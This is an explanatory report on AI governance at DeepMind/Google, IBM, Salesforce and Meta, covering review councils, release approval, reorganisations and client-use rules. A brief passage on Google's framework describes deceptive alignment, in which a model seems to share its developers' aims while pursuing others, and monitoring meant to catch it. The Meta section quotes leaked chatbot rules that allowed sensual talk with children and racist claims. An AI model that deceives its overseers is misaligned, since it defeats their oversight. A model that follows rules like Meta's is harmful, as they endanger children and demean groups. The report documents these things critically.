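A second group at DeepMind, the AGI Safety Council, deals with extreme risks from powerful AI systems that may exist in future. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads it. The lab says this group works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council to protect its processes, systems and research. Their jobs are hard to separate, because a model with advanced hacking skills needs a release review and is also early evidence of the harm later models may do.

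In 2023 DeepMind was considering an unusually strict procedure for frontier models. Before training a model, the company would assign it a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of similar models, allowing a margin for error. During training, staff would check that the model was not doing significantly better than predicted. After training, they would apply the safeguards for its category. A team that wanted weaker safeguards could ask an expert committee, which would review test results and other evidence.

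This plan would have put the burden of proof on people who wanted to relax the rules. If the committee could not agree, the safeguards would presumably have stayed in place. An advisory council that has to object before anything changes is in a weaker position, particularly close to a launch.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose severe risks unless the company takes precautions. Google (2025) explained in a report to the OECD that some levels concerned misuse by people and others concerned deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but pursues different ones.

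Google tests for these abilities with "early warning evaluations". Each has an alert threshold meant to signal that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If models improve faster than expected, Google can test more often or change the threshold. The testers also give the model extra software and other aids, since outsiders will probably do the same after release.

An alert calls for a response plan. For a misuse risk, the plan may include security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and filters and monitoring to catch dangerous requests. For deceptive alignment, Google may use automated monitoring of the model's behavior. Somebody has to judge whether the plan is good enough, because the tests can only show that one is needed.

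Google made that judgment for Gemini 3 in 2025. By then it had added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers a model's ability to change users' beliefs or behavior in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from outside companies, including Apollo Research. It then published a report on how it had tested the model against the thresholds and why it "ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". Google does not attribute the decision to a particular council or executive in its February 2026 summary of the case.

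### The forum that approves model releases

In the same February 2026 progress report, Google does identify Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the group that approves model releases in general. This makes the forum a deciding body, unlike the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google describes the forum in only part of a sentence and does not mention its members, voting rules, or whether anyone can overrule it.

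The 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report mentions neither the Responsibility and Safety Council nor the AGI Safety Council. King was still DeepMind's vice president for responsibility when she signed the announcement, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). The lab's website still described both councils in March 2026.

Most likely, all three bodies existed in early 2026, with the forum approving releases and the two councils advising. The website may also have been out of date. If the forum had taken over the council's work on models, it would have been clearer where approval came from, but a launch forum is less suited to considering whether DeepMind should pursue a line of research or work with a particular partner.

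The AGI Futures Council is easy to confuse with Legg's group, but its agenda also includes scientific "moonshots" and the spread of AI's benefits. It gives Alphabet's directors a regular forum for discussing AI risks with senior managers. But because it focuses on the long term, the directors would not necessarily hear that a model due for release next month had done badly on a safety test.

| Body | Known members | Role | Latest known mention |
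|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | DeepMind leaders, with Ibrahim and King as co-chairs | Advises on research, projects and collaborations | March 2026 |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg as leader | Works on extreme risks from future AI | March 2026 |
| Responsible AI Council | Senior Google executives | Assesses new and high-risk questions about models | October 2023 |
| Launch Review forum | None named | Approves model releases | February 2026 |
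| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors | Advises on long-term opportunities and risks | February 2026 |

### Hassabis becomes chair

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over the lab and now reports to Sundar Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis explained the change to employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wanted time to "focus on the big picture" and influence how artificial general intelligence develops. Pichai wanted the company to speed up its work and stay at the frontier. Neither message mentioned the lab's review bodies.

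Google was under pressure at the time. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and several leading researchers had left for competitors, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Cai (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had told hundreds of DeepMind employees in April to move faster. Brin had also pushed for more resources for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself without human help, a subject on which an AGI Safety Council would be expected to have a view.

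Google delayed its new flagship model by two months because it lagged behind competitors at tasks such as coding. There is no comparable report of Google delaying a launch because the council asked for more time.

An advisory council depends heavily on the person it advises. Hassabis had sometimes worked against projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue, according to earlier Reuters reporting, though his allies at Google rejected the idea that he neglected the business. He had also publicly justified dropping the ban on weapons, so he was not a reliable defender of strict limits. Kavukcuoglu knows the review process well, having been the first author of DeepMind's account of AlphaFold. But he is now responsible for Gemini's competitive position, and Hassabis can only advise him.

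### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

At a meeting on August 6, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Two people described the meeting to Cai. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the changes or employees' concerns.

The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that one of these moves would place DeepMind's AI responsibility team, which had about 90 members, in global affairs, the division in charge of lobbying and public policy. The Journal's reporter, Erin Woo, had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the wider reorganization to early September.

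Besides writing policies, the team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. Some members told their managers that the move would make their research less independent. They also feared they would know less about what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what to test. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes the Journal's story, adds that some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind and that Google refused.

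Google denied that its safety work would suffer. It said that many of its teams worked on AI safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Combining the teams could reduce duplicated work and help staff apply lessons from one product to another.

But the staff's argument about access was much the same as the one Pichai gave in 2024 for moving other responsible AI teams into DeepMind. Both arrangements have advantages, but Google did not explain in its statement why being close to the developers had become less important.

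The staff's fear about independence is harder to judge. Inside DeepMind, the team worked for a lab whose leader urgently needed a better Gemini. Its managers in global affairs should have less to lose from a delayed launch, so the team might even find it easier to report a bad result. But those managers also deal with governments, and a finding that Gemini could help someone make a chemical weapon would be awkward for colleagues trying to persuade lawmakers that Google needed no new rules.

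Before the transfer, at least some of DeepMind's safety staff already had a boss who also handled policy. Tom Lue, a vice president at the lab, oversaw its legal and public policy teams as well as its frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*. Ibrahim was also responsible for both ethics and policy. The stronger objection to the transfer is about access, because developers can tell a nearby colleague about a change to a model weeks before anyone writes it up for another division.

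Global affairs also has a discouraging history with reviewers. Google's Responsible Innovation team was part of the same division in early 2024 when, according to four people, the team lost its leader and Google began to restructure it. A spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form. One example does not prove that the division is a bad place for such teams, but Kent Walker, its president in December 2022, had told Google's executives to support faster AI launches.

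### The council after the transfer

Google has not publicly said what happened to the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the known reports of the transfer do not mention it. Since its members came from across DeepMind, Google could move one team without closing the council. Kavukcuoglu could have kept the council with new members, or let it lapse once the Launch Review forum was approving models.

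The move's effect on the council depends largely on where King and the staff who prepared the Ethics and Safety Assessments now work. King's title suggests she was responsible for at least part of the team that moved, but there is no public confirmation that she went with it. If she did, one of the council's two chairs now works outside the lab whose projects it reviews. She would have more distance from DeepMind's leaders but be less able to find out about a project they had not submitted.

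The transfer also affects the Launch Review forum, regardless of what happened to the council. The forum presumably relies on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks when it approves a model, and the people who ran those tests now belong to another division. If they get late access to a new version of Gemini, the forum will have to postpone the release or approve the model with less evidence.

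## IBM's AI Ethics Board

IBM's AI Ethics Board, now called the Responsible Technology Board, mostly judges clients and their plans, because IBM sells AI mainly to other organizations. It less often judges whether a model is ready for the public. According to one of its chairs, the board can refuse a deal.

### From discussion to decisions

Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist, joined IBM in 2015 to work on AI ethics and brought together 40 colleagues to explore the subject, according to the World Economic Forum's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (2021). The group published a paper in which IBM committed to creating an ethics board. According to *Responsible Use of Technology* (Ganapini, 2021), the board was meant to "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" how IBM and its clients developed and used AI.

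Claims Journal (2021), reprinting a Reuters report, dates the board to 2018, while IBM says the board received its mandate in 2019. Rossi has co-chaired it since then, at first with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer.

Rossi described the board's early years in *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022), a Carnegie Council podcast interview. The board began mainly as a place for members to discuss AI ethics and learn what other divisions were doing. One early project was a glossary, because employees around the world used the same terms to mean different things. IBM later restructured the board so that it could make decisions that the divisions would adopt.

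### Members and levels

Every business division, including research, products, marketing and legal, has a member on the board. Rossi said these members were the top people in their divisions and could carry out the board's decisions there. The board had about 20 members in 2021. IBM's (2024) review of the board's first five years named several, including the chief sustainability officer, a senior researcher, a policy specialist and the general manager who ran product management for data and AI software. As at Microsoft and Google, some of the people who judge AI products also have a stake in selling them.

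The board is the center of a larger structure, which IBM describes in an article by Montgomery and Rossi.

| Level | Who belongs to it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Advisory Committee | IBM's most senior leaders | Oversees the board and helps set strategy and risk tolerance |
| AI Ethics Board | Leaders from every division | Sets policy and reviews the riskier cases |
| AI Ethics Project Office | Staff under the chief privacy officer | Helps set the board's agenda and connects the levels |
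| Focal points | Trained representatives in each business unit | Screen cases and send the harder ones to the board |
| Advocacy network | Employee volunteers | Promote the principles among colleagues |

IBM had more than 345,000 employees in 2021, so a board of 20 could not have looked at every project. The board depends on the focal points, much as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI depends on its champs. The focal points and champs have the same conflict of interest.

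No outsiders have a formal seat at any level. Rossi said IBM had decided against an external advisory board because it preferred to work with many organizations instead of a fixed group of advisers. IBM may well hear a wider range of opinions this way, but the people it meets at conferences and in partnerships do not see the cases it reviews.

### A client's request for fever detection

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to customize its face recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. This is the only request for which IBM has publicly described both the board's answer and its reasons. Montgomery told Reuters about it in 2021 but did not name the client or describe each step. IBM's general procedure shows how such a request would reach the board.

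The team that wants to make the sale must first talk to the focal point in its unit. The focal point considers what data went into the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later repurpose it in a harmful way. According to *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* (Reed, 2024), an article on IBM's website about a case study by the research firm Gartner, the focal point also asks whether the project could violate anyone's rights, whether it complies with privacy law and industry regulations, and whether it fits IBM's principles.

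Focal points can also look up earlier decisions and a list of uses that always need the board's approval. They can clear low-risk cases themselves, which saves time for the sales team and the board. For riskier cases, they complete a formal risk assessment and escalate the case.

A fever detector raises several of these concerns. It collects health information, often from people who have no real choice about walking past the camera. It may also leave the client with photographs that somebody could later use to identify visitors or track employees. A focal point would have had good reason to send the request to the board.

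The board can approve a project as it is, approve it with restrictions in the client's contract, or refuse it. Rossi gave three grounds for refusal: the technology is not good enough, the use is wrong, or the client does not share IBM's values. On the third ground, the board could turn away a client even if the proposed project looked harmless.

The board refused the fever detector. Montgomery said it had concluded that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, since nobody would keep photographs for an AI database. Reviewers of a finished product can easily miss the option of manual checks because they compare the product with a safer version of itself. Manual checks also have drawbacks, such as longer lines and a greater risk of infection for the guard. The board could also have allowed the system on condition that the client deleted every image immediately, and Montgomery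 did not say why it rejected that option.

IBM also wrote general rules for pandemic products. By July 2020 the board was applying them to new projects, according to IBM's summary of an online discussion that included Montgomery. The rules required products to have built-in privacy and security, and tightly restricted what data the products could collect and how anyone could use it. It is unclear whether these rules existed when the board considered the fever detector.

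IBM describes focal points as reducing risks and passing cases upward, not as refusing cases. In practice, a sales team might drop a doubtful project after talking to one, and the board would never hear of it. The Policy Advisory Committee oversees the board, so it could presumably reverse a refusal, but there is no known case of it doing so.

### Leaving face recognition

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, wrote to members of Congress on June 8, 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. He said the company no longer offered "general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020), and that it opposed the use of any technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Google had already declined to sell a general-purpose face recognition product, but IBM was withdrawing one it had on the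 market.

The decision followed more than two years of criticism from human rights and privacy advocates, according to a person familiar with it cited in The Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020). In 2018, researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ made more mistakes with women and people of color than with white men. Within three days of Krishna's letter, Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of their face recognition software to police.

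A Morningstar analyst said that face recognition was a very small part of IBM's business and that she did not expect giving it up to have much financial effect. IBM kept related technology, such as face scans that unlock a device and software that recognizes objects.

Krishna announced the exit, and press accounts from that week do not mention the board. The fever detector request is the best reason to think the board had some influence, but its date is unclear. Claims Journal places the exit six months after the board examined the request, which is impossible if the request came during the pandemic and the exit was Krishna's letter. If the board refused the request before the exit, it turned down work with a technology IBM was still selling, but if it refused afterward, it only applied a policy the chief executive had already announced.

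### The Home Office contract

Three years later, IBM agreed to build a face-matching system for the British government. The Home Office (2023) published notice of the award on July 21, 2023. Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and The Verge, that the contract was worth £54.7 million. IBM would start with fingerprints, add face matching for immigration officials, and then extend it to law enforcement.

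The system compares a photograph with many others in a database. In September 2020 IBM had described this "one-to-many" matching as the kind of face recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Campaigners from Black Lives Matter UK and Amnesty International said the contract was incompatible with the company's promises.

IBM denied this. Its spokesman said the system would help police and immigration officers identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs, and could not accept video, which officers would typically need to pick out a face in a crowd. This is a real difference, and one-to-many matching also has ordinary uses. Biometric Update reports that the contract covers passports and visas too, where such a search could reveal that one person has applied under two names. Krishna's promise was also limited to "general purpose" software, which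 a system built for one customer arguably is not. But a reader of his 2020 letter would hardly have expected IBM to build face matching for the police three years later.

It is unknown whether the board reviewed the contract. Under IBM's criteria it should have, since the customers included police and immigration officers and the project could affect people's rights. If the board approved the contract, its members interpreted the 2020 promise narrowly, and if nobody sent it to the board, IBM probably bypassed its own process. Because the project was divided into stages, a reviewer who considered only the fingerprint system would have found much less to object to than one who considered the whole plan.

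### What changes when the customer is a business

IBM's sales teams usually know who the client is and what the client wants, so the board can judge a particular use and write limits into the contract. A company that launches a public chatbot cannot ask each user how they plan to use it. In its published accounts, IBM does not explain who checks the contract limits after a sale or how often clients have broken them.

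IBM also has a commercial reason to be careful. Rossi said in *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics* (Baram, 2021) that a company should not do something that damages its clients' trust just because regulation allows it. But the people most at risk are often not the clients. A bank that buys a system for judging loans may trust IBM completely even if the applicants it rejects have never heard of the company. The fever case is encouraging because the board refused a system that the client wanted in order to protect the people the cameras would have scanned.

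This arrangement is harder to apply to generative AI. IBM released a family of its Granite models as open source in May 2024. Anyone can download these models without explaining a project to IBM, so a focal point has no client to ask about and no contract in which to set limits. A release review therefore matters more for these models than for most of what IBM sells. IBM says it built governance into the process that produced Granite, but its five-year review does not describe a decision by the board to release the models.

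The board's published work on generative AI consists of guidance. It wrote a paper on the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI. IBM based its Risk Atlas, which lists more than 60 risks, on the paper and added the material to watsonx.governance, software it sells for managing AI. A questionnaire in the software helps customers identify which risks apply to their projects. The board also published a paper on how AI should support human judgment instead of replacing it. The board is not known to have publicly refused, delayed or restricted any generative AI product.

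The board also looks ahead to emerging technologies. By September 2021, it had begun discussing implants and wearable devices that connect computers to the brain. Montgomery said these could help people with impairments control their movements, but that hackers might also use them to manipulate thoughts.

### The lack of independent evidence

IBM does not appear to publish how many cases its board reviews. The five-year review includes other totals, such as more than 600 technology suppliers trained in ethics by the end of 2023, but not how many projects the board approved, restricted or refused. Microsoft publishes a count of its sensitive use cases without naming most of the customers, so confidentiality is not a convincing reason to withhold a total.

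The evidence that the board has refused work comes from its own chairs. Montgomery described one case and Rossi spoke of refusals in general. Both were in a position to know, and Montgomery's example is specific enough to be credible, but no client, former employee or internal document has publicly confirmed it.

Outside studies of the board are not very independent either. The World Economic Forum wrote its case study with Santa Clara University the year Krishna became co-chair of the Forum's Global AI Action Alliance. Ganapini, who summarized the study favorably, disclosed that she was working with a research team led by Rossi. Gartner's study describes a framework that IBM's business and privacy leaders developed, and IBM uses the study in its marketing.

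IBM has had a financial interest in the board's reputation for years. In January 2021 it offered other organizations its governance structure and consulting expertise, according to the World Economic Forum's *Media Fact Sheet and FAQ Global AI Action Alliance* (2021). Because a scandal would embarrass IBM in front of customers who buy its advice on AI governance, the company has good reason to make its own system work and equally good reason to keep quiet about failures.

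IBM's executives are not known to have misled the board, overridden it or launched a product without a required review. That is a better record than OpenAI's or Google's, but outsiders learned about those companies' lapses from a trial, leaked documents and unhappy employees. IBM's board has not had comparable scrutiny. Its business clients rarely want publicity, and a flawed system may carry the client's name instead of IBM's. The lack of reported lapses could therefore mean that the board works well, that it rarely opposes a valuable deal, or that nobody has made the bypasses public.

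Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters in 2021 that company ethics committees could be better than any other solution if they were truly transparent and independent, but that this was unrealistic.

### The board in 2026

Rossi still co-chairs the board, now with Betsy Greytok, according to IBM's current page on responsible technology. Montgomery, who co-chaired it with Rossi for its first five years, left to become chief privacy and trust officer at General Motors, according to NACD's *Christina Montgomery*. The board's new name reflects a remit that now includes quantum computing as well as AI.

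On the same page, Greytok and Rossi compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "aren't there to stop us" but let the company drive faster. In 2022 Rossi had been more willing to discuss stopping projects, and said that the board sometimes found no way to make a project fit IBM's values and so did not deliver it.

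## Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use

Salesforce, like IBM, sells mainly to other organizations, which use its cloud software to keep track of their customers, run online shops and build AI agents. Since 2018 its Office of Ethical and Humane Use has worked on what those organizations may do with the products. The office mostly drafts rules for all customers, rather than judging clients one at a time as IBM's board does, and executives decide whether to adopt the rules.

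### The protest over a border contract

In June 2018 the United States government was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border. US Customs and Border Protection used Salesforce's software to modernize its recruiting, manage border activities and deal with the public, according to MediaPost's *Salesforce Hires Paula Goldman As Chief Ethical Officer*. Salesforce employees wrote that the company's values were "being tested now" and asked Marc Benioff, the chief executive, to re-examine the contract, Fortune (2018) reported.

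More than 650 people signed, but Benioff refused to reconsider. In a memo to staff that Fortune described, he called the separations immoral and said he had given money to legal groups helping the families. He argued that Salesforce's software was not involved in the policy. Software for recruiting officers does not separate families, but "managing border activities" could include work much closer to family separation. In July, RAICES, a Texas nonprofit that helps separated families, turned down $250,000 from Salesforce (Bach, 2018, *Why a Nonprofit That Helps Separated Migrant Families Turned Down a $250,000 Donation*).

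Benioff announced the new office the same month. He wanted to stop playing "ethics whack-a-mole" with one controversy after another, according to the World Economic Forum's 2022 case study of Salesforce. The employees who wrote the letter had asked for something similar. One of them, Emily Witt, recalled that they wanted the company to examine how people used all its products. They therefore got much of the general reform they wanted, but Benioff kept the contract.

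The case study is the fullest account of how the office works, but it is not independent. Two of its four lead authors worked at Salesforce, which had also paid for two employees to lead the Forum project that produced it. The study is more useful on procedure than on disagreements.

In December 2018 Salesforce hired Paula Goldman, an outside member of its new advisory council, to run the office. She had led a lab on technology and society at Omidyar Network, an investment firm set up by eBay's founder. Salesforce announced that she would start on January 7, 2019, and report to Tony Prophet, the chief equality officer.

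### A permanent office and a part-time council

An office has full-time staff who can answer an engineer's question the same day, look up earlier decisions and follow up with a product team about a missing test. Council members have other jobs and meet only occasionally. They may notice what the staff have overlooked, but they depend on the staff to tell them what is going on.

Salesforce's Ethical Use Advisory Council consists of executives, front-line employees and outside experts, such as human rights advocates and AI ethics researchers. This makes it a hybrid board, unlike IBM's, which has no seats for outsiders. The full council meets every quarter, and smaller groups meet more often to discuss urgent or specialized questions.

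Salesforce pays the outside experts and any employees below vice president for this work, and has told them that the money should not stop them from holding the company accountable. The employees' salaries are probably a bigger problem for their independence than the fee, since they might have to object to something their own managers want. The outside experts can quit more easily, but the case study does not mention any right to publish their advice.

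### From a concern to a clause

Most questions start with the office's own research or with an employee, who can send an email, post in a Slack channel, book a consultation or use a confidential portal that the office shares with the legal department. The office's policy staff check how urgent the problem is and whether an existing rule or another team can deal with it. If there is no precedent, they investigate, with five questions in mind:

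- How directly does the use of Salesforce's technology lead to the harm?
- How badly does the use conflict with the company's values and principles?
- How much would the proposed action reduce the harm?
- What legal and political issues does it raise around the world?
- What are other leading technology companies doing about it?

The first question resembles Benioff's defense of the CBP contract. A company that supplies databases and office tools can nearly always say somebody else did the harm, so the answer depends largely on how strictly the staff read "directly". The last question helps Salesforce learn from others but makes it harder to argue for a rule that no competitor has.

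The staff may run focus groups, interview people affected by the problem and consult advocacy groups. They then take a recommendation to a subcommittee of the council, whose members comment on it and ask for more information. Reaching a consensus usually takes several meetings. The case study does not mention a vote. Consensus gives a stubborn member some influence over the wording, but executives who receive the agreed text may never learn how strongly someone objected.

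Senior executives make the final decision. In 2022 these were Salesforce's two co-chief executives, one of them Benioff. If they approve the recommendation, the office works with lawyers, sales staff and others to add a clause to the acceptable use policy, which covers customers of all Salesforce services. Staff warn customers who may be affected and, where possible, help those who break the rule to comply.

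Salesforce deliberately makes these decisions for a whole product rather than customer by customer. A general rule treats rival customers equally and prevents salespeople from seeking exceptions for favored clients. This approach handles harmful uses better than harmful customers, because a government agency can do something objectionable with software that is acceptable in a shoe shop.

### The firearms rule

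In April 2019, three months after Goldman started, Salesforce barred customers from using its services to sell certain guns online to private citizens anywhere in the world. The Washington Examiner's *Salesforce restricts services to gun vendors* lists automatic firearms, 3D-printed guns, and semiautomatic firearms that take a detachable magazine. The ban also covered magazines that hold more than 10 rounds, according to Fox Business' *Salesforce.com Won't Sell Software to Some Gun-Selling Companies*.

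Salesforce did not announce the change, which The Washington Post first reported. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had reviewed similar policies in the industry and talked to "internal and external stakeholders". This matches two steps of the office's process. Salesforce credited the office's framework for the rule in 2020. Neither statement includes what the council advised or whether any members disagreed.

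The rule applied immediately to new customers, and to a small number of existing ones when their contracts expired. Camping World, a retailer that spent more than $1 million a year on Salesforce's e-commerce software, was probably one of those existing customers and would have to move its data and retrain its staff, according to Adpulp. Waiting for contracts to expire gave such companies time to find another supplier, but it also let the sales continue until then.

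A representative of the gun industry told the Washington Examiner that companies like Salesforce were trying to "choke off" a constitutional right by making it harder to do business. The Second Amendment limits the government and does not require a software company to serve every shop. A more serious form of the complaint is that if a few companies supply most of the software for online shopping, their private rules can have much the same effect as a law, though no legislature has passed them.

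This is the best evidence that the office's process can cost Salesforce money, because the rule applied to existing paying customers. But the sums were small for a company then worth about $120 billion. Salesforce was also following Shopify, a rival that had introduced a similar ban the year before. There is no sign that Benioff or other executives resisted the rule, so this case does not show what would happen if they did.

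### Rules for AI and for agents

Salesforce later added a separate policy for AI, which also covers other companies' AI products when they work with its services. Customers may not use the products for deepfakes, to predict whether someone belongs to a legally protected group, or to automate decisions with legal effects, according to CIO Dive. The ban on predicting protected groups would bar a shop from using the software to guess visitors' race from camera images, for example, but would not by itself prevent a customer from matching a face to a name, which was the main concern in the cases at Microsoft, Google and IBM.

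One of the office's earliest rules, in place by 2020, barred Salesforce's customers from using its bots in a way that misled people into thinking they were talking to a human. The rule has become more important now that Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for AI agents that answer a business's customers and carry out tasks for the business.

Salesforce's current principles for agents promise accuracy, safety testing, disclosure when people are dealing with AI, human oversight and efficient use of computing power. For higher-impact decisions, people are supposed to stay responsible and be able to step in. However, customers can adjust the guardrails and oversight settings to suit their own tolerance for risk. This apparently lets a business reduce human supervision of an agent as long as it follows the AI policy, although a gun dealer cannot opt out of the firearms rule.

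The difference matters most to government customers. Washington Technology's *Salesforce pitches AI agents as the government sheds staff* (2025) reports Salesforce's answer to a question about agents that help with adjudications, such as deciding a claim. The company's representative stressed human oversight, suggested starting with the easiest cases, and said agencies could test agents against their policy documents. Under the AI policy, a person would presumably have to make the decision, but an agency that has just lost staff will be tempted to let the remaining officials approve whatever the agent proposes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University warned that agents' freedom to act makes oversight harder.

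The office also helps with release review. Salesforce carried out more than 600 "trusted AI reviews" of its own products and features in its 2026 fiscal year, according to its *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report*. That figure does not show how many reviews changed or delayed a launch. Salesforce did make some specific product changes in earlier years. For example, its marketing software warns users about data fields that could introduce bias, such as age, race or ZIP code, though users can ignore the warning.

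### The offer to immigration enforcement

In October 2025 The New York Times reported that Salesforce had offered its AI to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency responsible for deportations. According to Gazetteer SF's *Dreamforce protestors demand Marc Benioff ‘support democracy’* (2026), the company proposed to help ICE triple its workforce by hiring 10,000 officers and agents "expeditiously". The Times had obtained a five-page memo, a spreadsheet of possible business with ICE, and slides about using AI to process tip-line reports and help with investigations. Salesforce confirmed that the documents were genuine but declined to comment in detail, according to The American Bazaar.

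It is unclear whether the Office of Ethical and Humane Use reviewed the offer. In 2022, the office's process began when somebody raised a concern, and it usually produced a rule about a type of use. IBM requires a sales team to talk to an ethics representative before a sale, but the published account of Salesforce's process contains no such step, so the sales team may not have bypassed a required review. Some of the documents also described opportunities that Salesforce was still exploring, so a review might have come later. Salesforce's Human Rights Steering Committee could also have considered the offer.

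A review might not have stopped it. Helping an agency recruit is legal and ordinary, and an agent that sorts tips for a human investigator does not formally make a legal decision. But the two proposals deserve different answers to the office's question about direct harm. The recruiting tool is several steps away from any deportation, while software that ranks tips influences whom officers visit. If the ranking is wrong, the person named in the tip will probably never know software was involved.

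Benioff's part in the offer matters because he has the final say on the office's recommendations. Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch* reported that he had offered the help, and KTVU's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE* reported that he had communicated with federal officials about it. Other outlets attribute the offer to the company. If Benioff did lead it, the office would have had to advise him against his own sale. Google's Project Nimbus raised a similar problem, since the executive who accepted the risks also ran the division that stood to earn the money.

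### The staff letter of 2026

The dispute resumed in February 2026, when Benioff joked at a company event in Las Vegas that ICE agents were in the building to monitor employees who had traveled from abroad. In *Marc Benioff 'Jokes' ICE Is Watching Salesforce Employees*, 404 Media reported seeing internal messages in which staff discussed the remark, and one employee described colleagues as furious.

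More than 1,400 employees signed a letter calling on Benioff to cancel any potential business with ICE. They were "deeply troubled" by the reported plans for recruiting and for vetting tips, according to HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff's insensitive ICE comment* (2026). Employees at Google and Palantir raised similar concerns that winter. Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) reports that Capgemini, a French technology company, said it would sell the American subsidiary that held its ICE contract. Leaving the business was therefore a realistic option for a company under such pressure.

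The letter had more than twice as many signatures as the 2018 letter and, like that one, went to Benioff. By then employees had an office, a council and several official channels for such a complaint. Some may have used them without the public knowing. But the signatories evidently did not think those channels were enough, and they were right that only Benioff and his senior colleagues could make the decision.

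Salesforce also faced pressure from outside the company. *The Buddhist Community Calling Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff to Action* (Madrid-Lilly, 2026) describes how followers of Thích Nhất Hạnh, a monk who had greatly influenced Benioff, brought a letter signed by more than 630 people and congregations to Salesforce's headquarters on August 25. On September 15, about 100 protesters gathered outside Dreamforce, the company's annual conference.

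Gazetteer SF reported that day that it was still unclear whether Salesforce had dropped its potential business with ICE. It is also unclear whether Salesforce already had contracts with ICE, because the employees wrote about potential deals and the protesters about existing contracts. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, is a long-standing customer, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*.

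A shareholder proposal posted by PRI, an investor network, called for a report on whether Salesforce's AI complies with the company's human rights commitments and how the directors oversee the risks. Such a report could show whether anyone had reviewed the ICE offer.

### Leadership and reporting line in 2026

Goldman still ran the office in September 2026, when she published *Manage the Machine*, a guide to working with AI. She joined Salesforce as a vice president and is now also an executive vice president of product, according to her UN Global Compact biography. Rob Katz, a vice president in the office, has co-led the responsible AI team, according to an undated LRN profile.

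By 2021 Salesforce had moved the office from the equality department to the product organization and merged it with the teams for ethical AI, accessibility and inclusive design. The staff gained more influence over how engineers build products, but they also became part of the organization whose launches they review and lost the direct line to the chief executive that they had through the equality department.

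Salesforce does not say in its main public accounts who Goldman's manager is or how many people work for her. A chart in its FY26 report lists eight key executives, but not Goldman. The chart includes the advisory council as one of the committees that put policy into practice across the company.

The office's link to the board of directors has become harder to trace. In 2022, the office's leaders met every quarter with the board's Privacy and Ethical Use Committee. The board now has a Cybersecurity and Privacy Committee, and none of its committees has "ethical use" in its name. Salesforce still counts the Cybersecurity and Privacy Committee among the bodies that oversee its AI, so the directors may still oversee ethical use under a different committee name.

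## Meta's risk reviews and its chatbot rules

It is unclear whether Salesforce's ethics staff ever saw the offer to ICE, but several departments at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, did review its chatbot rules. They approved passages that let the chatbots flirt with children. Meta later called those passages an error.

### What the chatbot rules allowed

Reuters disclosed Meta's chatbot rules in August 2025. The rules, which Meta called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used them to decide which replies were acceptable when building and training the chatbots. According to the Reuters story carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example allowed it to tell a shirtless eight-year-old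 that "every inch of you is a masterpiece".

The rules did bar a chatbot from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Another rule, quoted in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, forbade describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. Outside the sections on children, the rules let a chatbot argue that Black people are "dumber than white people", despite a general ban on hate speech. They also let it write that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that this was untrue.

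According to the document, the replies it allowed were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". This approach is reasonable because contractors who judge large numbers of replies need to know which ones are acceptable, even for ugly requests. For instance, the standards suggested answering a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. But this approach also meant that the people approving the standards were considering what Meta would tolerate rather than what it wanted its chatbots to be like.

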